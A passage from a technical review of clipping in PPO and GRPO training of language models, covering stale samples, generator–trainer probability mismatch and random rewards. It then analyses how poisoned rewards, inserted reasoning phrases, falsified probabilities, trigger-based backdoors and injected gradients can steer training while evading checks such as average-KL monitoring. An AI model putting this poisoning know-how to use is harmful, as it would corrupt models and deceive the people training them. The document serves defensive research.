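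An earlier paper by Engstrom's group kept clipping but removed the extras used alongside it, and found that training went badly. Wang and colleagues responded that removing clipping is just as harmful. PPO failed on all their robotics tasks when they loosened or removed clipping, which they call "critical and indispensable".

The two groups trained the unclipped policy under very different conditions. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings without clipping and found learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's (on Humanoid, 0.00002 instead of 0.00015). Their search also led them to gradient-norm limits of 0.1, 4 and 0.5 for the three tasks, whereas the settings listed for their PPO runs appear to leave gradient-norm clipping off. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0003 for their robotics tasks. If their unclipped version used it too, its learning rate was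 four to fifteen times the rates that Engstrom's group found best.

Garg and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tried eight learning rates and chose 0.0003 for PPO and 0.00008 for the version without clips. At the lower rate, the unclipped version controlled the mean KL divergence between successive policies about as well as PPO did. It still scored lower on most tasks, possibly because it also had no gradient-norm clipping. With 20 or 30 epochs per batch instead of ten, its performance fell further, even though the mean KL divergence remained under control.

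Training on these tasks can stay stable without clipping, but clipping allows a learning rate several times higher. Sun and colleagues also trained without clipping, but their early stopping rule also limits policy updates.

None of these experiments included poisoned data. With poisoned data, these substitutes are less equivalent to clipping. A low learning rate slows learning from clean and poisoned samples alike. Without ratio clipping, a poisoned sample with a positive advantage keeps its gradient through every epoch, and the weight on that gradient grows as the action becomes more likely.

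### Clipping-free training of language models

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced ratio clipping with the smooth penalty from Simple Policy Optimization. Their method, CFPO, still limits updates because the penalty restrains each token's ratio.

A comparison of GRPO and CFPO used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without a reference penalty. The number of times training reused each batch varied. GRPO raised the reward faster at first, but it became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most settings. CFPO lasted longer, but at 16 passes it broke down on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models and stayed stable only on the 3-billion one. When both methods were stable, their accuracy on a standard set of competition problems was similar,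 though CFPO did worse on grade-school problems with two of the three base models.

In a second set of runs, splitting each batch into as many as eight minibatches did not by itself make GRPO collapse. Combining this with four passes sometimes did, although four passes alone did not. Judging by the number of models reported, each setting was run once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

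They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a learned model of human preferences. The baseline was RLOO, which keeps ratio clipping but computes each advantage as a response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the √(N − 1) cap doesn't apply. Both methods used a reference penalty in these runs:

| Benchmark | Before training | RLOO | CFPO |
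|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

RLOO's responses grew longer during training, which raised its reward and raw win rate but improved its adjusted win rate much less. CFPO's responses stayed about the same length. Removing the reference penalty lowered the general average to 0.505 for RLOO and 0.572 for CFPO, so CFPO depended less on the penalty.

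The CFPO model seems to have exploited the flawed reward less, but its reward also rose more slowly. Çağatan and colleagues compare the models at the end of training, when the CFPO model may simply have moved less from its starting point. A comparison at equal distance from the starting model would show whether the penalty itself helps or whether RLOO with a lower learning rate would do as well.

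## Stale samples, mismatched probabilities and random rewards in language-model training

Clipping compares the current policy's probabilities with those recorded when the samples were generated. In language-model training, the recorded probabilities can be a thousand gradient steps old, or come from different software that computes them slightly differently. In both cases, clipping can remove useful gradients and keep harmful ones, even without an attacker. Clipping can also push a policy in a particular direction when the rewards are random.

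### Why systems train on old responses

A language model writes its responses one token at a time, which is slow, so large systems use one program to generate text and another to train. Whenever the generator needs the latest policy, the system has to copy billions of parameters to it. To switch quickly between the programs, the system often keeps the optimiser's data in memory during generation, which leaves less room for generating responses in parallel.

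Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, measure staleness as the number of gradient steps that training takes on one batch before it generates the next. A common value is 4. Raising it to 1,024 reduces the batches and parameter transfers needed for 4,096 gradient steps from 1,024 of each to four of each. Other systems generate and train at the same time on separate processors, so the trainer receives responses from policies that are some steps behind. In such a system, Tian and colleagues found that the trainer spent 24.2% of its time waiting for responses with a maximum lag of 4 steps, and 0.6% with a maximum lag of 1,024.

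Each response in these runs is used in only one gradient step. If the policy has moved far enough by then, a token's ratio may already be outside the clip range, in which case the token never contributes a gradient. The clip range stays centred on the policy that generated the batch. With four batches per run and an upper limit of 1.2, a token's own gradients can roughly double its probability in a given context (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), ignoring overshoot and the effects of other samples.

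Tian and colleagues found that standard clipping held back learning. At a staleness of 1,024, more and more tokens fell outside the clipping range as the policy changed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.3% at a staleness of 4.

### Relaxed clipping and the later collapse

Widening the range to between 0 and 5 made the model learn quickly again, so the old responses still contained useful information. But training collapsed later in the run.

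A ratio can't fall below 0, so with this range clipping never removes the gradient from a token with a negative advantage. For 1,024 gradient steps, training keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers that the old policy wrote, even if the current policy has stopped writing them. The average ratio of negative-advantage tokens dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed but stayed close to 1 in the stable runs.

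Tian and colleagues then removed different parts of the wrong answers to find out which gradients caused the collapse. They looked for tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Removing only these tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the first of them did.

The extreme tokens do little harm because their gradients are multiplied by their tiny ratios. The tokens after them can do more. Suppose the 50th token of a wrong answer has become 20,000 times less likely, so the current policy almost never writes the answer's first 50 tokens. If the 51st token has a ratio of 0.9, its gradient still gets nearly full weight, because a token's ratio doesn't reflect how unlikely the preceding text has become. Training then keeps changing the shared parameters to suit text that the model hardly ever produces. The surrogate objective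 has this weakness even with fresher samples, because it weights states by how often the old policy visits them, but stale samples make it much worse.

Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the range of 0 to 5 but drops a negative-advantage response entirely if any of its tokens has a ratio below the threshold. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, with total training hours in brackets.

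| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 (22.7) | 18.3 (19.3) | 22.9 (18.6) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 (23.7) | 41.8 (17.9) | 48.0 (18.1) |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 (20.5) | 25.5 (13.3) | 29.7 (12.4) |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 (58.2) | 41.2 (23.6) | 48.2 (25.9) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 (61.9) | 60.2 (54.5) | 68.6 (51.3) |

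μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on every model, and on average training ran about 1.5 times as fast as standard GRPO. The scores are somewhat flattering to all the methods, because Tian and colleagues tested each run every 200 gradient steps and reported the version that did best on these same benchmarks. That choice would also hide a late collapse. Fresh samples still matter, since training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single batch for all 4,096 steps lowered its accuracy from 48.0% to 45.7%.

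Long gaps between batches would probably do more harm when rewards are corrupted. If a false reward makes a bad behavior more common, the next batch contains more examples of it, and accurate rewards can then make it less common again. At a staleness of 1,024, that correction may not come for a thousand gradient steps.

### Too many negative samples

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, also blame negative advantages for instability when training on stale data. With staler samples, their GRPO runs clipped more tokens, lost entropy faster and eventually collapsed suddenly, while training on fresh samples remained stable. Tokens with a positive advantage were fewer than those with a negative one and contributed less to the objective.

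This happens partly because models write longer responses to hard questions, which they more often get wrong. For example, a group of eight responses might have two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and six wrong ones of 2,000 tokens each. The eight advantages add up to zero, but if the objective sums over tokens, the wrong answers have twice the total weight of the correct ones. Early in training, most answers are wrong, so there are also more negative samples.

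BAPO, a method from Xi and colleagues, replaces the fixed clip range with one that changes at every gradient step. It raises both limits in small increments until positive-advantage tokens make up at least a chosen share of the objective. Raising the upper limit lets more positive-advantage tokens keep their gradients, while raising the lower limit toward 1 removes the gradients of negative-advantage tokens sooner.

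With the same model and data, BAPO beat ordinary clipping at every level of staleness tested. The BAPO paper also reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 87.1 and 80.0 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. That comparison is much weaker evidence for the clipping rule, because the two models also differ in their earlier training.

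μ-GRPO removes the lower limit and discards whole responses that have become too unlikely, while BAPO tightens the lower limit when negative tokens dominate. Although these changes are almost opposite, both stop training from continually lowering the probability of answers that the model is already unlikely to give. Similarly, in Qi and colleagues' experiment with DPPO, turning off the gradients of negative-advantage tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to keep training stable.

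BAPO's balancing rule uses only the sign of the advantage, so it also increases the influence of false positive rewards. If most responses in a batch get low rewards, BAPO raises the upper clipping limit for the few with high rewards, including any whose high reward an attacker planted. False negative rewards lose some of their influence for the same reason.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

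Tian and colleagues note that systems typically generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with software that splits the model across many processors. Even with the same parameters, the two programs do arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities.

If the system uses the generator's figure as the old probability, the ratio no longer starts at 1. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.4 before any gradient step. With ε = 0.2, the first gradient step treats the token as follows:

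| Recorded old probability | Starting ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | weight 1 | weight 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | no gradient | weight 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | weight 0.5 | no gradient |

When the recorded probability of a token is half the trainer's, samples with a positive advantage contribute no gradient and samples with a negative advantage contribute twice the usual gradient. Even if half the samples have an advantage of +1 and half −1, so that their gradients should cancel, training lowers the token's probability. When the recorded probability is too high, training can only raise the token's probability. These errors take effect from the first gradient step, so they affect even training with one step per batch, where clipping normally has no effect.

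Errors of this size are extreme, but smaller ones still matter. If the recorded probability is 10% too low, the ratio starts at 1.11, which uses up more than half of the room below the upper limit before training begins.

The doubled weight is correct if the generator really chose the token 20% of the time. The token then appears in the batch half as often as it would under the trainer's policy, so each appearance should count twice. The error then comes from clipping, which drops the positive samples and keeps the negative ones. If the generator chose the token 40% of the time but recorded 20% by mistake, the doubled weight is also wrong.

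One remedy is to split the ratio into two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}$$

Here π_gen is the generator's probability and π_old is the trainer's probability for the same parameters. Clipping applies only to the first part, which starts at exactly 1. The second part is a fixed weight that corrects for the mismatch, usually capped so that a few rare tokens can't dominate. In the example where the generator's actual probability is 0.2, positive and negative samples now both get a weight of 2 and cancel as they should.

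The correction requires the trainer to process every response again to compute π_old. μ-GRPO skips this pass and uses the probabilities the generator recorded, so its ratios include any mismatch. Because it allows ratios from 0 to 5, a small mismatch rarely sets a gradient to zero. Ignoring π_gen also keeps the starting ratio at 1, but doesn't correct for the samples coming from a slightly different policy.

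*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes reducing the mismatch itself by changing the number format. Many systems use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP16, also 16-bit, has a smaller range and finer steps. Near 20, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16 and about 0.016 apart in FP16. If a rare token's logit is near 20, and the generator rounds it down while the trainer rounds it up, the token's probability differs by about 13% with BF16 and 1.6% with FP16. Because FP16 has a smaller range, very small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up first.

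An attacker can also interfere by falsifying the recorded probabilities, without changing any reward. When training is spread over many computers, a participant could report half the true probability for every token. If the trainer used those values in its ratios, it would ignore that participant's good responses and penalise the bad ones twice as hard. Recomputing the old probabilities in the trainer would reveal the false values.

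### Random rewards that improve accuracy

If every response gets a reward by coin flip, training should teach the model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with GRPO and found a large gain. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, started at 49.4%. After 300 training steps it had risen by these amounts:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
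|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answer among 64 earlier responses | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. When the chance was zero, all the advantages were zero, so the model didn't change.

The gains depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness usually did not improve the Llama and OLMo models in the same experiments, and could make them worse. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers despite being unable to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, roughly twice as often as answers without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

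Much of this benefit didn't require training. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. In an online critique of several such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat prompting the model with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

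On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards therefore seem to bring out what a model has already learned, possibly including memorised answers.

### How clipping gives random rewards a direction

When rewards are random, the average advantage of any response is zero, so the ordinary policy gradient also averages to zero. Shao and colleagues derive a nonzero average gradient for the clipped objective.

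Suppose eight responses to a prompt begin with the same token, and coin flips give four of them an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. All eight have the same ratio for that token. While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, their gradients cancel. If other samples raise the ratio to 1.3, the four positive samples lose their gradients and the four negative ones lower the token's probability. If the ratio falls to 0.7, only the positive samples keep their gradients, and they raise the probability.

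This pull favours tokens that are already common. A token with an old probability above 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit, so clipping can only push its probability up. A rarer token can cross either limit, and the push down is stronger because it has a weight of at least 1.2, while the push up has a weight of at most 0.8. Over many policy updates, random rewards move the probabilities up and down, and clipping favours the common tokens. If the model's most common approach is also its most accurate, as using Python is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rises.

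To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code, enlarged the minibatch to cover the whole batch, and shrank the batch to a single minibatch. The last two leave one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in accuracy and code use. But further runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the June 2025 version of the paper, but named clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

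### Entropy and DAPO's higher upper limit

A policy that favours common tokens more and more loses entropy, and its responses become nearly identical. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much each limit contributes. For random rewards and a small step of one kind of policy gradient, the change in a state's entropy *H* is proportional to

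$$p\,\big(I_{\text{low}}-H\big)\;-\;q\,\big(I_{\text{high}}-H\big)$$

Here *p* is the current policy's probability of choosing a token whose ratio is below the lower limit, and *q* is its probability of choosing one whose ratio is above the upper limit. *I* is the average of −log π over those tokens, which is large when they are rare. Entropy is the average of −log π over all tokens.

In most states, a language model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Suppose the entropy is 0.5 and the tokens outside the clip range have a probability of about 0.01, so *I* is about 4.6 and both brackets are positive. The lower limit then raises entropy by stopping training from pushing rare tokens lower, and the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping rare tokens from rising. Since *p* and *q* are probabilities under the current policy, tokens that have risen get more weight than tokens that have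 fallen, which may be why a symmetric range tends to lower entropy overall.

Park and colleagues point out that the signs could differ for a policy that spreads its probability more evenly. Their proof also assumes separate parameters for each state, whereas in a real network all states share them.

DAPO raises the upper limit to counter the loss of entropy. Its clip range is 0.8 to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage can reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before its gradient turns off. This small difference compounds, so after ten policy updates that each end at the limit, the probability has grown almost twelvefold with DAPO and sixfold with the ordinary range. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training reduce the probabilities of rare tokens further.

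Cai and colleagues object that the higher limit also helps tokens that are already likely. A token with probability 0.8 could previously reach 0.96 before losing its gradient, and under DAPO it can reach 1. Even so, the effects in Xi and colleagues' experiments were in the directions the theory predicts. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made entropy fall faster.

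DAPO's looser limit lets rare tokens gain more probability, including when a poisoned sample rewards an unusual response. It allows those tokens about 7% more probability per policy update than the ordinary limit does, and that gain also compounds over repeated updates.

### The dispute over clipping bias

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with settings taken from *Spurious Rewards* and got nearly the opposite result. Several of their runs without clipping improved, and clipping sometimes lowered accuracy. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

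They calculate that under these settings the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping, and conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful signal. That conclusion doesn't follow from the sizes alone, because with random rewards the unclipped part is as likely to be positive as negative and mostly cancels over time, while a consistent bias accumulates. If random steps are 17 times as large as a steady drift, the total drift matches the typical sum of the random steps after about 17², or roughly 290, steps. The calculation doesn't show that the bias is consistent, but it also doesn't rule out an effect in a run of 300 steps.

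Their experiments are a stronger objection, because accuracy improved both in some runs with clipping, which lowered entropy, and in some without it, which raised entropy. Falling entropy therefore can't be the whole explanation for gains from random rewards, although Park and colleagues describe it as the consistent driver. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses also improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. Clipping served its original purpose there by keeping training stable.

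Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their responses in a harmful way. For a group of *G* responses with *n* correct ones, they calculate the average loss of useful signal as

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 responses, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. Accurate rewards would have provided exactly that much signal, so random rewards leave no signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why stronger models fluctuate less, which Chen and colleagues also observed, but not why they would improve.

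They also argue that memorised test questions can't account for the gains. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also have been trained on the questions, did not improve as much, so memorisation isn't sufficient. It could still be necessary, because they report signs that the Llama model that improved had a base model and a teacher model that were both trained on MATH-500.

Both groups agree that training on random rewards without clipping gives very different results from run to run. Clipping probably adds a bias toward the model's existing behavior, but the experiments don't establish how much of the 21-point gain comes from that bias and how much from chance.

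The dispute complicates experiments with poisoned rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can gain over 20 points from rewards that carry no information, so its improvement while an attacker corrupts its rewards is weak evidence that training resisted the attack.

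## How fast corrupted feedback can move a clipped policy

Clipping slows a policy's movement in any direction, so it may look like a defence against poisoning. The argument has five steps:

1. Clipping caps the credit that one sample can earn in a policy update.
2. So probability ratios stay near 1.
3. So each policy update changes the policy only a little.
4. So a harmful change takes many policy updates.
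5. So the people running the training have time to notice.

The cap on credit applies only to corruption that passes through the clipped objective. The cap equals ε times the size of the advantage, so a larger false reward raises it.

Capping the credit for changing a probability ratio doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays near 1. Schulman and colleagues claim only that clipping "removes the incentive" to leave the clip range. Ratios stay inside the range if gradient steps are small and samples barely affect one another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, over 30% of ratios ended outside it on three of six robotics tasks.

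PPO computes ratios only for the actions in the batch, so it can't ensure that the whole policy changes only a little, which would require the ratio of every action in every state to stay near 1. Even a small change can do harm. If a policy picks a safe action 52% of the time and a dangerous one 48%, a single policy update within the clip range can make the dangerous action more likely than the safe one.

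The number of updates a harmful change takes depends mostly on how common the behaviour was to begin with. Someone who monitors only the average reward may never notice a backdoor that needs a particular trigger.

### Where corruption enters

Corrupted rewards and preference labels affect the policy update through the advantage. Suppose two of the eight responses in a GRPO group are correct. Each correct response has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If an attacker gets one wrong response marked as correct, its advantage rises to +1.29. The two correct responses drop to the same value because three responses now share the reward, and clipping applies the same limit to all three.

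Clipping helps more when clean samples counteract the falsely rewarded ones, because only the falsely rewarded ones then lose their gradients at the upper limit. If the poisoned prompts contain a trigger, such as a rare phrase that appears in no clean prompt, the batch has no clean samples from those states. Clean samples from other prompts can then counteract the change only through the shared parameters.

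An attacker who supplies samples can poison training without false rewards. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied GRPO spread over several computers that exchange their responses and score them locally. The attacker takes a correct solution and inserts an unwanted phrase into the reasoning. A checker that checks only the format and the final answer gives the response full reward, and GRPO assigns the same positive advantage to every token, including the inserted ones.

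The effect of clipping on such a phrase depends on the recorded old probability. Suppose the honest policy has a one-in-a-million chance of starting the phrase, while the attacker's program always writes it. If the trainer used the attacker's true probability of 1, the ratio for the phrase's first token would be 0.000001, and the token would have almost no weight. If the trainer instead computes the old probability from its own copy of the policy, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and the token has full weight. Recomputing the probabilities stops an attacker from falsifying them, but it also hides that the honest policy would hardly ever have produced the sample.

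A system that accepts outside samples therefore needs to check where they came from. *INTELLECT-2* describes a system in which volunteers' computers generate responses and trusted machines compute the gradients. The trainer recomputes the probabilities, and separate validators test each response by rerunning the model over the text and comparing its internal activations with a record the volunteer submitted. The validators also check the probabilities of the chosen tokens, require the token that ends a response to have had a probability above 0.1, and reject rewards and advantages outside preset bounds. A seed fixes which questions each computer gets, so volunteers can't pick easy ones.

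Comparing activations shows that the volunteer ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. The token probability check tests whether the model wrote the text, but it is meant to catch volunteers who generate text with a smaller model. A planted phrase of five tokens in a response of several thousand would barely change the overall distribution of probabilities, so this check might miss it.

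Injected gradients come from a participant who sends the trainer a gradient instead of a sample. PPO clips inside the objective, before differentiation, so clipping can't limit a gradient that someone adds afterwards.

### Growth under an ideal clip

Suppose an ideal clip kept the ratio of every action in every state between 0.8 and 1.2 over each policy update, and an attacker pushed one action to its limit every time. After *n* updates, a probability *p* could rise to at most p × 1.2ⁿ or fall to at least p × 0.8ⁿ. Getting from *p* up to *q* would take

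$$n=\frac{\ln(q/p)}{\ln 1.2}$$

updates, rounded up:

| Change in probability | Policy updates |
|---|---|
| One in a million to one half | 72 |
| 1% to one half | 22 |
| 40% to above one half | 2 |
| One half down to 0.5% | 21 |
| 0.5% back up to one half | 26 |

The last two rows differ because a fall of 20% takes more than a rise of 20% to undo.

A robotics run of a million time steps, with 2,048 samples per batch, has 488 policy updates. Even the longest of these changes, at 72 updates, would take up only 15% of the run. There is even less time to notice it, because nearly all of the visible change happens in the last 22 updates. After the first 50, the action's probability is only 0.9%, so someone checking a few dozen samples by hand will probably not see it.

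### Rare actions

The estimate of 72 updates assumes that every batch contains the action, because an attacker who controls only the rewards can't reward something the policy never does. At a probability of one in a million, a batch of 2,048 samples from the same state contains the action once in about 488 batches. If the probability grew by a factor of 1.2 each time the action appeared and stayed the same otherwise, it would take about 3,000 policy updates on average to reach one half. Almost all of those updates would pass before the action had appeared a few dozen times. An action that starts at 1% appears about 20 times per batch, so the estimate of 22 updates for it barely changes.

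The rarity of a behavior therefore protects a policy from false rewards for it far better than clipping does. An attacker would do better to reward something the policy already does occasionally, or to supply the samples directly. In the experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, where a quarter of the responses came from the attacker, an improbable phrase spread to nearly all of the honest models' responses within about 40 rounds. Clipping had no effect in these experiments because training took only one gradient step per batch, and there was no reference penalty.

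An attacker who can change only the rewards can also lead the learner to rare situations step by step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of the estimated total reward for every state and action. If the attacker attaches the same false reward to an action every time, the number of steps needed to succeed can grow exponentially with the number of states, because random exploration seldom reaches the distant ones. An attacker who watches the table can first reward moves towards a chosen state and then teach the unwanted action there. The number of steps then grows only polynomially, if the attacker has few target states and can use larger false rewards.

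The same analysis gives a limit below which the attack fails however long it runs. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the table's estimates end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values. Suppose the best action in every state is worth 1 more than the next best, and γ is 0.9. Any Δ below 0.05 can't change which action has the highest estimate, while a Δ above 0.95 is enough to make the learner prefer the next best action. Making it prefer an even worse action may take a larger Δ. These limits depend on the gaps between actions, not on the speed of learning. The proofs don't cover PPO, but clipping probably doesn't provide a similar threshold, because it limits only speed.

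### Overshoot, substitutes and phrases

In practice, ratios also overshoot the clipping limit. If an action's probability doubled in every policy update, it would rise from one in a million to one half in 19 updates instead of 72. If it quadrupled, it would take 10. The largest ratios in robotics training exceed 4, but only for a few extreme samples, and there is no reason to expect these to include the same action every time. To move the policy this quickly, an attacker would need large gradient steps that consistently favour the same action.

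Suppressing an action can be much faster than the table suggests, even without overshoot. Suppose a policy has two actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker rewards the bad one. The bad action's samples keep their gradients until its ratio reaches 1.2, so its probability can rise to 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.864. In the fourth update the ratio can't reach 1.2, because 1.2 × 0.864 is more than 1, so these samples can keep raising the bad action's probability until it is almost 1. Over the four updates, the good action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.28, 0.136 and then close to zero. An ideal clip would keep it from falling below 0.8 times its previous value in each update, but PPO's lower limit only turns off the gradients of the good action's own samples.

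For a language model, the number of updates also depends on how a phrase's improbability is spread over its tokens. A ten-token phrase might have a total probability of one in a million. If the first token has that probability and the other nine are certain to follow, the phrase needs 72 updates to reach a probability of one half. If each token instead has a probability of about 0.25, each update can raise all ten probabilities by a factor of 1.2, and the phrase reaches one half in 8 updates.

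All these figures give a sense of scale rather than a forecast, because they treat each state separately. States share the policy's parameters, so poisoned samples in common states can also make the same action more likely in rare ones, where it might otherwise have taken thousands of updates to appear. Clean samples can spread their influence in the same way.

### Clipping has no memory

Every ratio resets to 1 after each policy update, so the clipped objective doesn't depend on where the policy was ten updates ago. Schulman and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty could be used alongside clipping, but their penalty also measures divergence from the old policy, so it resets to zero after each update.

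An attacker who always pushes in the same direction can move the policy further than random updates of the same size typically would. Suppose each update moves a Gaussian policy's mean by a fifth of its standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.02. If the directions are random, after ten updates the mean will typically be about 0.63 standard deviations from where it started, a KL divergence of 0.2. If the updates all go the same way, it will be two standard deviations away, a KL divergence of 2.

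### The reference penalty

Limiting the total drift requires a comparison with something that doesn't move. Language-model training often uses a reference penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from a fixed starting model. If *U* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,U(x,y)/\beta}$$

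An attacker who adds a false bonus *b* to one response multiplies its odds against the others by e^(b/β), where β is the strength of the reference penalty. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half multiplies its odds by about a million, which takes a bonus of about 13.8β. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 1.38, more than a correct answer usually earns. With β = 0.001, which Zhang, Kim and colleagues tried with GRPO, it would be 0.014. GRPO rescales its rewards, which changes the exact numbers, but a small false bonus can still shift the policy a lot when the reference penalty is weak.

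The penalty complements clipping because it limits where training ends up, not how fast it gets there. However, it penalizes useful new behaviors at the same rate as harmful ones.

The average KL divergence from the starting model is also a poor way to detect backdoors. If a trigger makes the model give a response half the time that the starting model gives one time in a million, the KL divergence on that prompt is about 6.2. But if only one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the average over all prompts rises by just 0.006, which would be hard to notice even though the KL penalty still applies in full on the triggered prompts.

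### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward *U* as the sum of a response's true value *V* and an error *X*. They ask whether a policy can get a high reward from the error alone while staying close to the starting model. The answer depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed, which here means that the probability of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential in *t*.

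Their construction picks a high threshold *t* and makes rewards above it more likely, so that they occur with a probability of *c/t*. Each such reward is worth more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

where P is the probability under the starting model. For *c* = 10, the cost with a heavy tail (P = t⁻³) and a light one (P = e⁻ᵗ) comes out as follows:

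| Threshold *t* | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average reward requires less and less KL divergence as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail, the required KL divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, that policy is hardly more useful than the starting model. With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

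These proofs show that such policies exist, not that PPO finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text from a Llama model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normal, which means light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They couldn't search every possible string, but they found no sign that a policy could exploit these models for a large reward while keeping its KL divergence small.

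An attacker who can set rewards directly can create a heavy tail in the rewards by assigning very large values to rare responses. Bounding the rewards prevents this, as Kwa and colleagues note, and GRPO's normalisation also caps an outlier's advantage.

Bounds don't help with the second problem. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, but their proof assumes that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. They doubt that ordinary reward errors are independent, and a poisoner's errors are not, because the attacker deliberately gives high rewards to harmful responses. A false reward of 1 from a checker is bounded and light-tailed, but it can still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

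### Injected gradients

Some systems split training between many workers that send gradients to a server. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

Plain averaging lets one such worker control the result completely. Suppose a server averages ten gradients, and the attacker sends one of them and knows the other nine. To make the average equal any chosen vector *v*, the attacker sends 10*v* minus the sum of the other nine. Gradient-norm clipping and Adam can limit the size of the step, but not its direction. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 320 gradient steps per policy update, a steady injected gradient can move each parameter by about 0.1 per update, which is comparable to a typical weight in a small network.

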